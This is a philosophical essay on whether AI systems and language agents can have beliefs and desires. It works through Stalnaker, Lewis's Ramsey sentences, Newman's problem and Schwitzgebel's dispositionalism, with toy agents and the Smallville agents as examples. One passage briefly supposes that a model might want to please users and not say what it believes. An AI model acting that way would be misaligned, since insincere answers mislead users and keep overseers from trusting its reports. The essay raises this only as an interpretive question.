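The agent at the two doors watches someone put the apple behind the left door and enters a state that, in good light and with working eyes, it would be in only if the apple were on the left. So it believes that the apple is on the left, and since it then goes left, it must want the apple. If the content of a state depends on what normally causes it, a critic will find it harder to insist that the agent mistakes apples for batteries and wants a battery, because apples normally cause this state.

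The causal condition improves the definition, but it means we can no longer tell what a system believes just from what it would do. We also need to know which of its states depend on which features of the world. A network that goes left whatever it sees may have no state that depends on where the apple is. If so, the causal condition gives us no reason to credit it with either belief, and neither the apple pair nor the battery pair is justified. This conclusion seems right, but a behaviorist couldn't have reached it from the outputs alone.

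### Can we describe optimal conditions without mental terms?

Stalnaker wanted to explain how a purely physical thing can have beliefs and desires. Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes, set out two requirements for such an account in 1987. The beliefs it attributes must agree with those we would ordinarily attribute, and it must specify the states, the conditions and the notion of information without relying on other beliefs or on meanings.

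"Optimal conditions" is the difficult phrase. Suppose a man looks at a dark sky and comes to believe that it is about to rain. For this belief to be a reliable sign of rain, he has to be awake and paying attention, know what dark clouds usually bring, and not want good weather so much that he refuses to admit rain is coming. Most of these conditions are mental, and the last is about a desire. If the definition of optimal conditions has to mention them, Stalnaker's causal condition only moves the circularity into that definition.

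One way to avoid mental words is to define optimal conditions biologically. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a proposal by Dennis Stampe, who explained them as the biologically normal conditions that ensure the mechanisms producing a state work well. But mechanisms that work well can still mislead. A zoo visitor who sees a cleverly painted mule may believe it is a zebra, although nothing is wrong with her eyes or brain. We would like to exclude such cases by requiring that nobody is deceiving her, but "deceiving" is a mental word.

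Jerry Fodor handled the mule differently. Both zebras and painted mules cause people to think of zebras, but painted mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras had no such effect, neither would the mules, but zebras would still have it if the mules did not. On Fodor's account, this is why the thought is about zebras. His condition also avoids mental words, but he meant it for single concepts, so a defender of Stalnaker would need to extend it to whole beliefs, such as the man's belief about the rain.

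Networks have no biology, but training might play a similar role, since it selects states that help a network do well. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can select for states that track the world, because such states help a language model predict text. But much of what people write is false, and a model that predicts it accurately is working as training shaped it to. Proper functioning therefore does less to ensure that a language model's states track the world than it does for an animal's vision. Nobody has shown that optimal conditions cannot be specified without mental terms, but somebody still has to explain what Stalnaker's phrase means, and the explanation may have to be different for networks.

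### The party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the joint condition to test whether a system has beliefs and desires. A dispositionalist has to check whether the system's behavioral dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. They argue that language agents pass this test, and their main example is the Smallville agent that planned a Valentine's Day party.

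The agents in Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023, ran on the language model GPT-3.5. The model rated the importance of the observations in an agent's memory file, picked out those relevant to the agent's situation, and drew general conclusions from them. It then wrote a plan for the day, which it could revise as things happened. The program included the goal of planning the party and a summary of recent events in the model's input for this planning step.

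When a resident suggested an activity, the agent's record changed, and its plans changed with it, while its goal remained the same, which is the pattern Stalnaker's definitions require. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little would connect a day of separate conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape. They conclude that every viable theory that attributes beliefs and desires based on dispositions to act will attribute them to language agents.

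The example is persuasive, but it describes only what one agent did, and the test concerns everything it would do. An experimenter could tell the agent that the venue had burned down, or that a guest had left town, and see whether it moved the party or crossed off the name. A different belief and desire might also pass the test. If the agent wanted to play whatever character its file describes, and believed that this character wants a party, it would send the same invitations. The causal condition does not obviously decide between the two pairs, because the agent's behavior depends on a sentence in the file on either interpretation.

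Suppose an agent passes the joint test. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior we can usefully predict in this way is "by definition" an intentional system, roughly one with beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, prefers to treat the success of such explanations as evidence of agency. He compares this success to a driving license, which indicates that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to drive. On List's view, the joint test would support the claim that dispositions are evidence of goals, even if it did not define goals.

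### Are the dispositions stable enough?

A language model might not have the right kind of dispositions to test. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that for philosophers like Stalnaker, belief and desire are a "package deal". A model could contain detailed representations of the world and still have no beliefs, if its behavior were too disorganized for any set of goals to explain. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that slightly rewording a question can greatly change a language model's response. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires.

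Some changes in behavior don't count against a model. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, one version of ChatGPT tended to offer its partner a larger share of the money in a bargaining game after playing the partner's role. That could be instability, but it could also be a sensible response to experience. A change is troubling when it follows a rewording that adds no information. If a model advises someone to sell her house when she asks "Should I sell?" and to keep it when she asks "Would selling be wise?", it is hard to explain the different advice by a difference in the model's beliefs about the house.

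Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. One instance might want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a good poem. Pettit similarly allows that people may switch between inconsistent systems of belief. But if an interpreter can posit a new agent for every prompt, the test is as empty as it was when the interpreter could give the fruit-picking network a new desire for every pair of fruits. The suggestion is much more plausible for long tasks. A coding agent may divide a job into parts, edit many files, run tests and change its plan when they fail. If one belief-goal pair explains all those steps, it has passed a demanding test, even if the agent exists for only an afternoon.

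Goldstein and Levinstein also raise three doubts about coding agents. Users set the agents' goals, the agents typically begin each session with no memory of the last, and their behavior may come from a mix of influences, including training, hidden instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority. Only the third is a problem for Stalnaker's definitions. An agent can want something because someone else asked for it, as a waiter can want to bring the soup a customer ordered, and a desire does not have to last long. But if the influences conflict, there may be no single set of desires that the agent's actions would tend to satisfy. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is still open and call for more research on how far a model's plans survive changes in its prompts.

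They also consider that the instability may be only apparent. A model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it does not always say what it believes. List, who discusses the same worry about inconsistent answers, offers some support for the idea of stable underlying beliefs. He draws on Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that representing the world accurately would help a model predict text, so training might produce belief-like states even though nobody intended it to. But a model that wants to please and has stable beliefs could give the same answers as one that wants to be truthful and whose beliefs shift with the wording of the question. To decide between these explanations, we need evidence about what the model believes that does not assume its answers are sincere.

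## Ramsey sentences: defining all the states at once

Stalnaker's definitions still use the words "desire" and "belief". David Lewis found a way to define both without using either word. He borrowed a technique from Frank Ramsey, who had suggested that scientists could replace the new terms of a theory with variables.

### The detective's three suspects

Lewis illustrates the method in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) with a detective who explains a murder to the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and so on. The guests have never heard these names and the detective doesn't explain them, but they can follow the story because they understand all his other words. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock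 and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

A guest can define X without circularity by saying that there are three people who did all these things, and that X is the first of them. Defining each name separately would be circular, because X would be the person who gave Z the pipe and Z would be the person who got it from X.

Lewis calls the new names T-terms and all the other words O-terms. The O-terms are the words we understood before the theory, and they need not describe anything observable. His method has four steps.

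1. Write the theory as one long sentence containing the T-terms: T[t₁, …, tₙ].
2. Replace each T-term with its own variable wherever it occurs: T[x₁, …, xₙ].
3. Put "there are x₁, …, xₙ such that" at the front. The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ].
4. Define each T-term as a name for whatever plays its part. For example, t₁ names the first member of the one and only sequence of things that fits the formula in step 2.

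Philosophers call a sequence that fits the formula a realization of the theory, and they call its members realizers. A Ramsey sentence contains no T-terms, so it cannot define them. Rudolf Carnap had added a conditional saying that if anything realizes the theory, the things its T-terms name realize it. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis objects that this conditional does not settle what the terms name when the theory has several realizations or none. On Lewis's definition, they name nothing in either case. Chemists once thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Nothing does what their theory required of phlogiston, so we say there is no such thing.

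### A theory of the two-door agent

The two-door agent needs only a short theory. Believing that the apple is on the right also means believing that the battery is on the left, so four clauses are enough to describe what the agent does:

1. Believing that the apple is on the left and wanting the apple together tend to cause the agent to go left.
2. Believing that the apple is on the right and wanting the apple together tend to cause it to go right.
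3. Believing that the apple is on the left and wanting the battery together tend to cause it to go right.
4. Believing that the apple is on the right and wanting the battery together tend to cause it to go left.

Now replace the two beliefs with the variables b₁ and b₂, and the two desires with d₁ and d₂. The Ramsey sentence is:

> There are states b₁, b₂, d₁ and d₂ such that b₁ and d₁ together tend to cause the agent to go left, b₂ and d₁ to go right, b₁ and d₂ to go right, and b₂ and d₂ to go left.

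This sentence contains no mental words. We can then say that an agent wants the apple if and only if it has states that fit this description and is in d₁.

But several sets of states may fit. Suppose an engineer opens the agent and finds two switches, one at the front and one at the back. The agent goes left when both are up or both are down, and right otherwise. All four clauses would be true if the engineer took "front up" as b₁, "front down" as b₂, "back up" as d₁ and "back down" as d₂, and they would still be true if she exchanged up and down throughout. When both switches are up, the agent believes that the apple is on the left and wants the apple under the first assignment, but believes that the battery is on the left and wants the battery under the second. These are the same two pairs that the two-door formula did not distinguish. The engineer could also take the back switch as the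 belief and the front switch as the desire, since the clauses remain true when the switches are exchanged.

What is missing is any connection between the beliefs and the doors. We can supply it with two clauses about input:

5. If someone puts the apple behind the left door in front of the agent's camera, this tends to cause the agent to believe that the apple is on the left.
6. If someone puts the apple behind the right door in front of the agent's camera, this tends to cause the agent to believe that the apple is on the right.

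Suppose the engineer finds that the front switch goes up when the apple goes to the left and down when it goes to the right, while the back switch stays where it is. Then b₁ has to be "front up". The reversed reading fails because it requires the front switch to go down when the apple goes to the left, and the back switch can't be the belief because it doesn't respond to the apple. Once she has identified the beliefs, the first four clauses settle the desires. "Back up" is wanting the apple, because it combines with "front up" to send the agent left.

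Clauses 5 and 6 serve much the same purpose as Stalnaker's causal condition. The word "tends" keeps some of the vagueness of his "optimal conditions", but it isn't a mental word. If the theory is right about what belief is, the agent can occasionally mistake an apple for a battery, for example in bad light, but it can't always do so. A critic who rejects clause 5 has to explain what else makes a state a belief about apples.

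### Describing what the agent does

The circularity could return through the O-terms, because we often describe behavior in words that imply mental states. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis gives the example of a player kicking a ball to a teammate, a description that implies something about what the player wanted and believed. We could instead describe the angle of his knee and the speed of his foot, but most people don't know these details, and the description would not fit a player from another planet with a different shape.

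Lewis's solution is to describe the movement conditionally. The player's body moved in a way that, if there had been flat ground, a ball in front of him and a teammate some distance away, would have brought the ball within the teammate's reach. Lewis points out that this description could equally fit a mindless contraption thrashing about in free fall.

The two-door agent's outputs are easy to describe without mental words, since going left is just a change of position. A chatbot's outputs are strings of characters, which are also easy to describe this way, but a useful theory would group them as invitations, refusals or lies. We might describe an invitation as a message that would bring most residents of Smallville to the café at five. This description mentions the message's effect on other people but not what the agent wants. A lie seems harder to describe in this way.

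### Common sense or science?

Defining a person's mental states takes a much longer theory than defining the two-door agent's. Lewis first proposed collecting platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. He would include only platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows, because the meanings of ordinary words are common knowledge in the same way. To allow for a few mistakes, he required only that most of the platitudes be true. He later decided that this would not be enough, because we know folk psychology, our shared understanding of how people's minds work, much as we know the grammar of our language. We can tell which explanations of behavior fit it, but we can't write out its principles.

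A general theory does not need a separate variable for every belief. Lewis treats believing as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. Båve, in *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, gives sample clauses of this general kind, which amount to the following:

> If x believes that doing y will bring it about that p, and x desires that p, then, in suitable conditions, x does y.
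>
> If it looks to x as if p, then, in suitable conditions, x will believe that p.

The first covers all the clauses about what the two-door agent does, and the second covers both clauses about what it sees. Variables ranging over relations then replace "believes", "desires" and "looks".

Philosophers who use Ramsey sentences start from different theories of the mind. Bealer (1997) notes in *Self-Consciousness* that Sydney Shoemaker started from common sense, while Jerry Fodor at first preferred an idealized scientific psychology and Hilary Putnam preferred a machine table, which lists a computer's possible states and how it moves between them. The choice could affect whether an AI system has any desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that a theory drawn from the empirical study of human cognition may exclude language agents because they differ so much from people internally.

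Suppose psychologists discover that people forget what they learned last week faster if they have since learned something similar. If the theory that defines mental states includes this finding as a clause, a language agent that keeps its memories in a text file will not fit the theory. It would be odd to conclude from this that the agent doesn't want to hold a party, and a common-sense theory would leave the clause out. But a common-sense theory with very few clauses will be true of the box with two switches, which few people would say wants anything.

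The best arrangement seems to be Lewis's, in which common sense supplies the parts and science finds out what plays them. He puts it as an argument:

Mental state M is, by definition, whatever plays role R. We learn from science that physical state P plays role R. So M is P.

On this view, research on networks supplies the second premise. But nobody has written out the first premise in full for large systems. Lewis is confident that folk psychology is largely right because people have observed one another closely for thousands of years. People have observed chatbots for only a few years, and folk psychology may fit chatbots less well.

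### Can a behaviorist use the method?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role. Functionalists have long used Ramsey sentences to answer the charge of circularity, and philosophers generally assumed that behaviorists couldn't use them, since behaviorists refuse to mention inner mental states. Schlosser argues that behaviorists can, because every disposition to behave has a causal basis, and a behaviorist may mention causal bases without describing them in mental terms.

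He illustrates this with someone who has drunk too much coffee. She is disposed to fall asleep when tired, and also to be nervous and alert after a lot of caffeine. We attribute both dispositions to the whole person, but their causal bases are states of parts of her, and those states can interfere with each other. Philosophers who analyzed dispositions with conditionals spoke only of what the whole person would do, so they had nothing for the variables to stand for. If the variables stand for causal bases, Schlosser says, a behaviorist can use the same Ramsey sentences as a functionalist. He thinks the remaining difference is that functionalists, unlike behaviorists, allow these inner states to be representations.

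This removes the circularity, but it is doubtful whether the result is behaviorism. Suppose a second box has a single dial with four positions instead of two switches. A wire runs from each position to the motor, so that positions 1 and 4 send the box left, and positions 2 and 3 send it right. When the apple goes behind the left door, a dial at 2 turns to 1, and a dial at 4 turns to 3. When the apple goes behind the right door, a dial at 1 turns to 2, and a dial at 3 turns to 4. If the two boxes start in matching states, they will respond identically to every sequence of scenes.

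Only the first box has one state that tracks the apple and another that stays the same and combines with it. In the second box, the nearest thing to wanting the apple is "having the dial at 1 or 2". If the Ramsey sentence requires separate causal bases for belief and desire, the first box satisfies it and the second does not, even though their behavioral dispositions are identical. No traditional behaviorist could accept that result. On a looser theory, "at 1 or 2" could count as a state, and then both boxes would want the apple, but we would need some limit on what counts as a state.

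Schlosser's version therefore resembles the theory of David Armstrong, which *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes as granting a good deal to behaviorism while holding that mental states are inner causes. Philosophers have never agreed on names for these positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes that Lewis called his view an identity theory, although it inspired what is now called analytic functionalism, and Lewis wrote that he had no idea whether he was a functionalist. For AI, it matters more that nobody could confirm that a system meets this kind of definition by testing its outputs alone. A record of what a network does would be evidence that suitable states exist inside it, but the definition would require the states themselves.

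Schlosser ultimately rejects behaviorism, partly because most desires are for outcomes rather than actions, and he doubts that dispositions to perform particular actions could ever capture them. For example, no particular kind of behavior goes with wanting to move to another town. The two-door theory suggests an answer. The state d₁ leads the agent to whichever door it believes has the apple, and this pattern across different beliefs, rather than a disposition to go left or right, is what makes d₁ a desire for the apple.

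Schlosser would reply that someone who has only just decided to move may have no beliefs yet about how to do it. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because she is already disposed to phone a landlord if she comes to believe that he has a flat to let. But she will probably first sit and think about where to go, and a theory that mentions only outward behavior does not cover this thinking.

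### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Saying that *some* relation arranges a collection of things in a certain pattern tells us almost nothing, because such a relation always exists if there are enough things. For any three pebbles, for example, some relation puts them in order from first to third, since a relation can simply be a list of pairs. A Ramsey sentence replaces terms with variables, so if the variables can stand for any property or relation, the sentence may be true of nearly everything.

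This can happen to the two-door theory. Imagine a third box that tosses a coin and goes left on heads and right on tails, ignoring the apple completely. Suppose we read the clauses as plain "if … then" statements, with no mention of causes, and let the variables stand for these properties:

- b₁: being in front of two doors with the apple on the left
- b₂: being in front of two doors with the apple on the right
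- d₁: being about to go to the door with the apple
- d₂: being about to go to the door with the battery

All six clauses are now true. For instance, if the apple is on the left and the box is about to go to the apple's door, it goes left. This would mean that the box wants the apple whenever the coin sends it to that door.

The obvious remedy is to keep the word "cause" in the clauses, with its meaning fixed. The coin alone sends the box left, and the apple's position makes no difference, so b₁ does not help to cause anything the box does. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis defended this kind of remedy against John Winnie's proof that scientific theories cannot have a unique realization. Winnie allowed certain old words to change their meaning when they apply to the theory's unobserved entities, and Lewis replied that there is no reason to allow this. "Bigger than" means the same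 for molecules as for melons, and "causes" means the same inside a brain as outside it.

Keeping "cause" fixed still allows some strange realizers, because we can build artificial properties out of real causes. Båve therefore also requires the realizers to be sufficiently natural, since otherwise the definitions become trivial. Lewis's example of an unnatural property is being a club or a tub or a pub, whose instances need not resemble one another. He thinks such properties don't cause anything. If some meat cooked because someone fried it in Footscray, it did not cook because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora". By the same reasoning, being at position 1 sends the dial box left, but being "at 1 or 2" doesn't cause anything.

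Lewis's wider account of what thoughts are about relies on a similar restriction. On this account, as Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality*, the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is roughly the admissible one that comes closest to making the theory true. If every interpretation were admissible, almost any theory could come out true.

Bealer thinks the appeal to naturalness concedes too much. He constructs a set of artificial properties that interact in exactly the same pattern as mental properties. He argues that the only way to exclude them is to require that mental properties themselves be natural, and he concludes that mental properties are basic and nonphysical. But this conclusion doesn't follow from the need for naturalness alone. Lewis identifies mental states with the physical states that play their roles, and physical states can be natural too.

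Newman's problem is therefore not fatal, but naturalness is a matter of degree, and nobody has a precise measure of it for brains or networks. One clue comes from Lewis, who argues that people keep track of one another's mental states quite easily, so those states must be simple in some way, even if the simplicity is hard to see in the physics. A supposed desire lacks this simplicity if the only way to describe it is to list everything the system would do.

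### When several states play the same part

Different systems may have different realizers. Lewis thought that pain might be one state in human beings and another in Martians, and he expected that artificial intelligences might soon have states quite unlike ours in the same roles. We can say that wanting the apple is "back up" in one machine and something else in another. He also warned against seeing differences where there are none. Two calculators of the same design may store the digit they carry in different registers because their selector switches are set differently, but in both the carried digit is in the register that the switch selects. Two copies of a network at different addresses in a computer's memory differ no more than these calculators do.

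A single system with several realizers is more troubling. Lewis at first held that the mental words would then name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He later preferred to say that they would be ambiguous.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Suppose the engineer installs a spare back switch that always moves with the original, and either switch alone can steer the box. "Wanting the apple" could then name the state of either switch, but the box wants the apple at the same times either way. But without clauses 5 and 6, one reading of the switches gives the box a desire for apples and the other gives it a desire for batteries. So the ambiguity is a problem only if choosing a different realizer would change which desires the system has, however many realizers there are.

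A state can also play its role imperfectly. Lewis counts a state as a desire if it comes close enough to playing the role, and he defines desire as the state that *typically* plays it. So he can accept that a completely paralyzed person still has desires, as does a determined deceiver who never acts on her real ones. If the engineer unplugs the motor of one switch box, we can still say that it wants the apple, because "back up" plays that role in other boxes of the same design. For a network, the natural comparison is with intact copies with the same weights.

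### Bealer's argument from self-consciousness

People do not only want things; they also know that they want them. A full theory of their minds would presumably include a clause like this:

7. If the agent wants the apple and considers what it wants, it tends to believe that it wants the apple.

Here "wants the apple" occurs twice, the second time inside a belief. When we replace it with a variable in both places, the clause becomes "If the agent is in d₁ and considers what it wants, it tends to believe that it is in d₁." But the value of d₁ is a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons. So the definition seems to imply that anyone who wants an apple and considers what she wants believes that her neurons are firing in that pattern, even though people knew that they wanted apples long before anyone had heard of neurons.

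Bealer makes this argument about pain and introspection, and holds that it defeats every reductive form of functionalism. Båve agrees that it defeats the standard form, which says that wanting something is having *some* state that plays the right role, and that the wanting is not identical to that state.

Lewis has a reply that standard functionalists lack, because he thinks the want *is* the physical state. A guest who hears the detective say that X fired three shots has a belief about Plum, though she may not yet know that X is Plum. Similarly, someone can have a belief about a state of her neurons while thinking of it only as wanting an apple. Båve notes that identity theorists may find the result harmless on this reading. Bealer maintains that his argument also applies to Lewis and Armstrong, but he assumes from the outset that the identity theory is false, an assumption Lewis doesn't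 have to accept.

Standard functionalists have tried other replies. McCullagh, in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, proposes that a self-conscious creature identifies her own states by roles that states could also play in simpler creatures. This suggests defining wanting in stages, first for agents that never think about their wants and then for agents that do. Bealer answers in *Fregean equivocation and ramsification on sparse theories* that leaving out clauses like the seventh exposes the definitions to a new family of counterexamples. Båve instead changes the account of what beliefs contain. In his view, the part it plays in a person's thinking makes something the concept of pain, and that concept is distinct from both the property of pain and any physical state that realizes it. A clause about self-knowledge therefore need not put a physical state inside the belief.

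The argument does not affect the two-door agent, because our theory of that agent has no clause about self-knowledge. It does apply to chatbots that report their own goals, if those reports express beliefs. If Bealer is right, we cannot define a reflective system's desires by this method, but we could still have good evidence of what they are.

### What could play the parts in a network

The variables could stand for several kinds of thing in a network. The easiest to inspect is text, such as the sentences in a Smallville agent's memory file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the designers intended these sentences to play the roles that folk psychology gives to beliefs and desires, so Lewis's theory implies fairly directly that the agents have both.

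However, a sentence in the file, such as "You want to plan a party", plays the part of a desire only if the program passes it to the model and the model's plans depend on it. Deleting the sentence should end the preparations, and changing "party" to "funeral" should change them. The file may also leave out some of what the agent wants. If training has made the model avoid quarrels whatever the file contains, the state responsible is not in the file.

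Activations, the numbers that a network computes from its present input, are another candidate. Like the front switch, they change as the input changes, so a pattern of activations could play the part of a belief about where the apple is. The pattern would have to arise when the apple goes to the left, and artificially raising or lowering it would have to change which door the agent chooses in the way the theory requires. If a user gives a chatbot a goal during a conversation, a pattern of activations may also realize that desire.

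The weights normally stay fixed while the network is running, as the back switch does, so they seem better suited to lasting goals that come from training. But each weight may contribute to many computations, including those that produce the network's beliefs, so it may be impossible to identify particular weights as the desire for apples. We could say instead that the desire is having the kind of weights that make a network seek apples, but this only redescribes the disposition without finding a state that explains it.

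A goal may have more than one of these realizers at once. When a language model reads the sentence about the party, it produces activations, and both the sentence and the activations help cause the invitations. This is usually as harmless as the spare switch, since the two are present or absent together. But if the model misreads the sentence as a request for a funeral, the two no longer match, and the activations are then the better candidate for the goal's realizer because the model's plans follow them.

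A network might work like the dial, with a single complicated state playing the roles of both belief and desire. This is less likely to be a problem than it first appears, because Lewis treats belief as one relation, so one state could realize all of the network's beliefs. But the theory still has to distinguish what the network believes from what it wants. If nothing in the network comes close to playing these two roles, then on his account "belief" and "desire" do not name anything in it. Either both words name something in the network or neither does, so it could not have goals without beliefs.

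A more tolerant functionalist might accept "at 1 or 2" as a desire. This seems reasonable for the dial box, because the list of positions is short and an engineer can use it to change the box's belief without changing its desire, by turning the dial from 1 to 2. In a large network, the corresponding list might be at least as long as a list of everything the network would do. "It wants the apple" would then only summarize the network's policy. The tester could still use that summary to predict which door the network will choose next, but an engineer would not know what to alter to correct the network's beliefs without changing its goal.

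## Adding dispositions to think, not only to act

A woman who has decided to move to another town may spend the first week only thinking about it. She notices advertisements for flats that she would have skipped a month earlier, works out what rent she could afford, and drops the idea of repainting her kitchen. None of this has to show in her behavior. A definition that lists only outward acts can describe her desire to move only by what she would do later or in other circumstances, and it leaves out how that desire is already changing her thinking.

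Eric Schwitzgebel's account of the mind also counts those changes. He calls it liberal dispositionalism because it admits more kinds of disposition than the behaviorists did. He first worked it out for belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013) extended it to attitudes in general, and *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) sketches how it applies to wanting.

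### Matching a stereotype

A stereotype, in Schwitzgebel's sense, is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person consists entirely of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight. To be hot-tempered is just to have enough of them. Schwitzgebel thinks that wanting works in the same way:

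> S wants that P if and only if S's dispositions match the stereotype for wanting that P, closely enough and in the respects that matter.

His example is wanting his daughter to do well in school. The stereotype includes dispositions of three kinds:

- **Behavioral:** not interfering with her homework, encouraging her when she does well, and providing what she needs.
- **Phenomenal**, which concern conscious experience: feeling good when he hears of her successes, disappointed when she fails, and anxious when she doesn't seem to be working.
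- **Cognitive**, which concern further mental states: making certain plans, and rejecting desires that conflict with this one, such as a desire that she drop out to pursue a career in fashion.

These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A father who wants his daughter to do well will not send her to do her homework if the house is on fire. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, so an undemonstrative father who never praises his daughter may still want her to do well. How closely a person's dispositions have to match the full set depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can say that she believes it. In other contexts we might hesitate.

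It can be hard to tell whether someone fits the stereotype for a belief poorly, or fits it well but something keeps this from showing. Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells a thirsty guest that there is none. This doesn't count against his having the belief, because he departs from the stereotype only when talking to thirsty guests. He still thinks "there's beer in my fridge", and he will go to the fridge when he wants one. If he denied having beer without intending to lie or misunderstanding anything, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways. Schwitzgebel considers turning this into a general rule for when to excuse a mismatch, but decides that it would only restate what "other things being equal" already means. He thinks we have to rely on practiced judgment, as scientists do with their own generalizations.

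### Wants that never reach action

The enlarged account can handle wants that cannot be expressed in behavior. Schwitzgebel discusses Galen Strawson's imagined "weather watchers," creatures that want certain kinds of weather and form beliefs about what is coming but are by nature unable to do anything about it. A weather watcher might hope all morning for sunshine, watch every gap in the clouds, and infer from the wind that the sky will clear by noon.

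A behaviorist could insist that the weather watchers would make the sun shine *if they were able to*. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that with triggering conditions this broad, we can always say that anyone with a desire has a disposition to act on it, so the claim becomes uninformative about desire. Schwitzgebel doesn't need such broad conditions. The weather watchers have the right dispositions to think and feel, and their incapacity excuses the missing behavior. If they lacked those inner dispositions too, he says, we would have no reason to think they believed anything.

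T. M. Scanlon made a disposition to think central to an important kind of desire. As *A puzzle about desire* summarizes his view, the thought of what a person desires keeps occurring to her in a favorable light, and her attention turns insistently to whatever seems to count in its favor. For example, a smoker on a long flight can't light a cigarette and doesn't try to, but he keeps working out how many hours remain before landing. Scanlon does not claim that all desires are like this.

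Including these dispositions also helps show why attributing wants is useful. People who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype usually have many of the others. If we learn that the woman has stopped planning to repaint her kitchen, we can guess that she will be pleased to hear of a job in another town. If she is indifferent to the job, we might begin to doubt that she wants to move.

### The circle returns

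The new items on the list are a problem because they are full of mental words. Making a plan means forming intentions based on what one believes, and "rejecting desires that conflict with this one" uses the word "desire", which we wanted to define. A father's plans also depend on his beliefs. If he thinks that private tutors do more harm than good, he will not plan to hire one, however much he wants his daughter to succeed.

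A disposition can be written as "disposed to do A when C". In the umbrella example, C was mental (believing that it will rain) but A was physical (taking an umbrella). In a disposition to plan, both are mental. So adding cognitive dispositions makes the circularity worse, at least for anyone who hoped to define wanting in terms of behavior.

Dispositions to think also do not resolve the two-door example by themselves. Suppose the agent opens the left door and finds a battery. It should be surprised if it believed the apple was there, but not if it believed the battery was. A disposition to be surprised would therefore tell us which belief it had, and so which thing it wanted, even if the surprise never showed in its behavior. But we would have to know which of its inner states was surprise. A critic who is willing to swap the two beliefs can also claim that the state we call surprise is really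 the agent's recognition that it was right. Whether the disposition settles the question depends on how we pick out states such as surprise, and there are three ways to do that.

In 2000, Schwitzgebel replied to the circularity objection by granting Chisholm that nobody can replace talk about the mind with talk about behavior, and saying that he never meant to. He wants his account to specify, one belief at a time, when we can properly say that a person believes something. He argues that mentioning the person's other beliefs is circular only for someone who wants to eliminate all talk of belief. He also thinks that, because he doesn't share that aim, he doesn't need to mention what causes a belief. Functionalists such as David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker included causes because they wanted definitions without mental words, and they could not get these from dispositions to behave.

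This answer is reasonable for a person, because we already know a great deal about what a father believes and how people generally think before we ask whether he wants his daughter to do well. We have no such knowledge of an unfamiliar network. A tester who cannot yet identify any of the network's beliefs or plans can't find out what it wants by using a stereotype that mentions them. In Humberstone's terms, the circle is then inferential as well as analytic.

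A more ambitious approach picks out the further states by their roles in behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory narrow dispositionalism if it mentions behavioral and perhaps cognitive dispositions but not phenomenal ones. They note that, for Stalnaker at least, the mental states that specify the cognitive dispositions are themselves picked out by how they help to explain behavior. For example, we might describe an intention to hire a tutor as a state that tends to lead to a phone call, given certain beliefs about whom to call. Wanting one's daughter to do well would be a state that tends to produce such intentions, and the chain would still end in something people do, however many steps we added.

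Schwitzgebel has since moved some way in this direction. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he says that ideally we could remove all the terms for cognitive dispositions at once by Lewis's method. The cognitive states would then be placeholders in a structure that we describe entirely in terms of behavior and conscious experience. This still doesn't reduce the mental to the physical, because the description still includes experience, but it goes well beyond classifying one belief at a time.

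It is not clear whether this approach requires the placeholders to be separate inner states. If a cognitive state is whatever leads to the right behavior, the box with two switches and the box with a dial have the same cognitive dispositions, and mentioning them adds nothing to a list of what the boxes would do. If the placeholders do have to be separate inner states, only the box with switches has them, and whether something has a desire depends on how it works inside. Schwitzgebel would not want that conclusion in general. He calls his view superficialism because he thinks beliefs depend only on a thing's "surface", which for him includes experience and cognitive dispositions but not brain states or low-level functional architecture.

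There may be a middle position. We could require only that a system have *some* state, whatever it is made of, that carries a plan from Monday to Friday and changes when new information arrives. Many different designs could meet this requirement, although, as with Lewis's definitions, we could not always confirm from a network's outputs alone that it does.

The remaining option is to describe the further states in computational terms. Putnam's machine table is an early example. One line in it might be "in state 4, given input X, move to state 7 and print nothing". This rule describes a disposition to enter another inner state without using any mental words. For a neural network, a researcher could describe how one pattern of activations tends to produce another.

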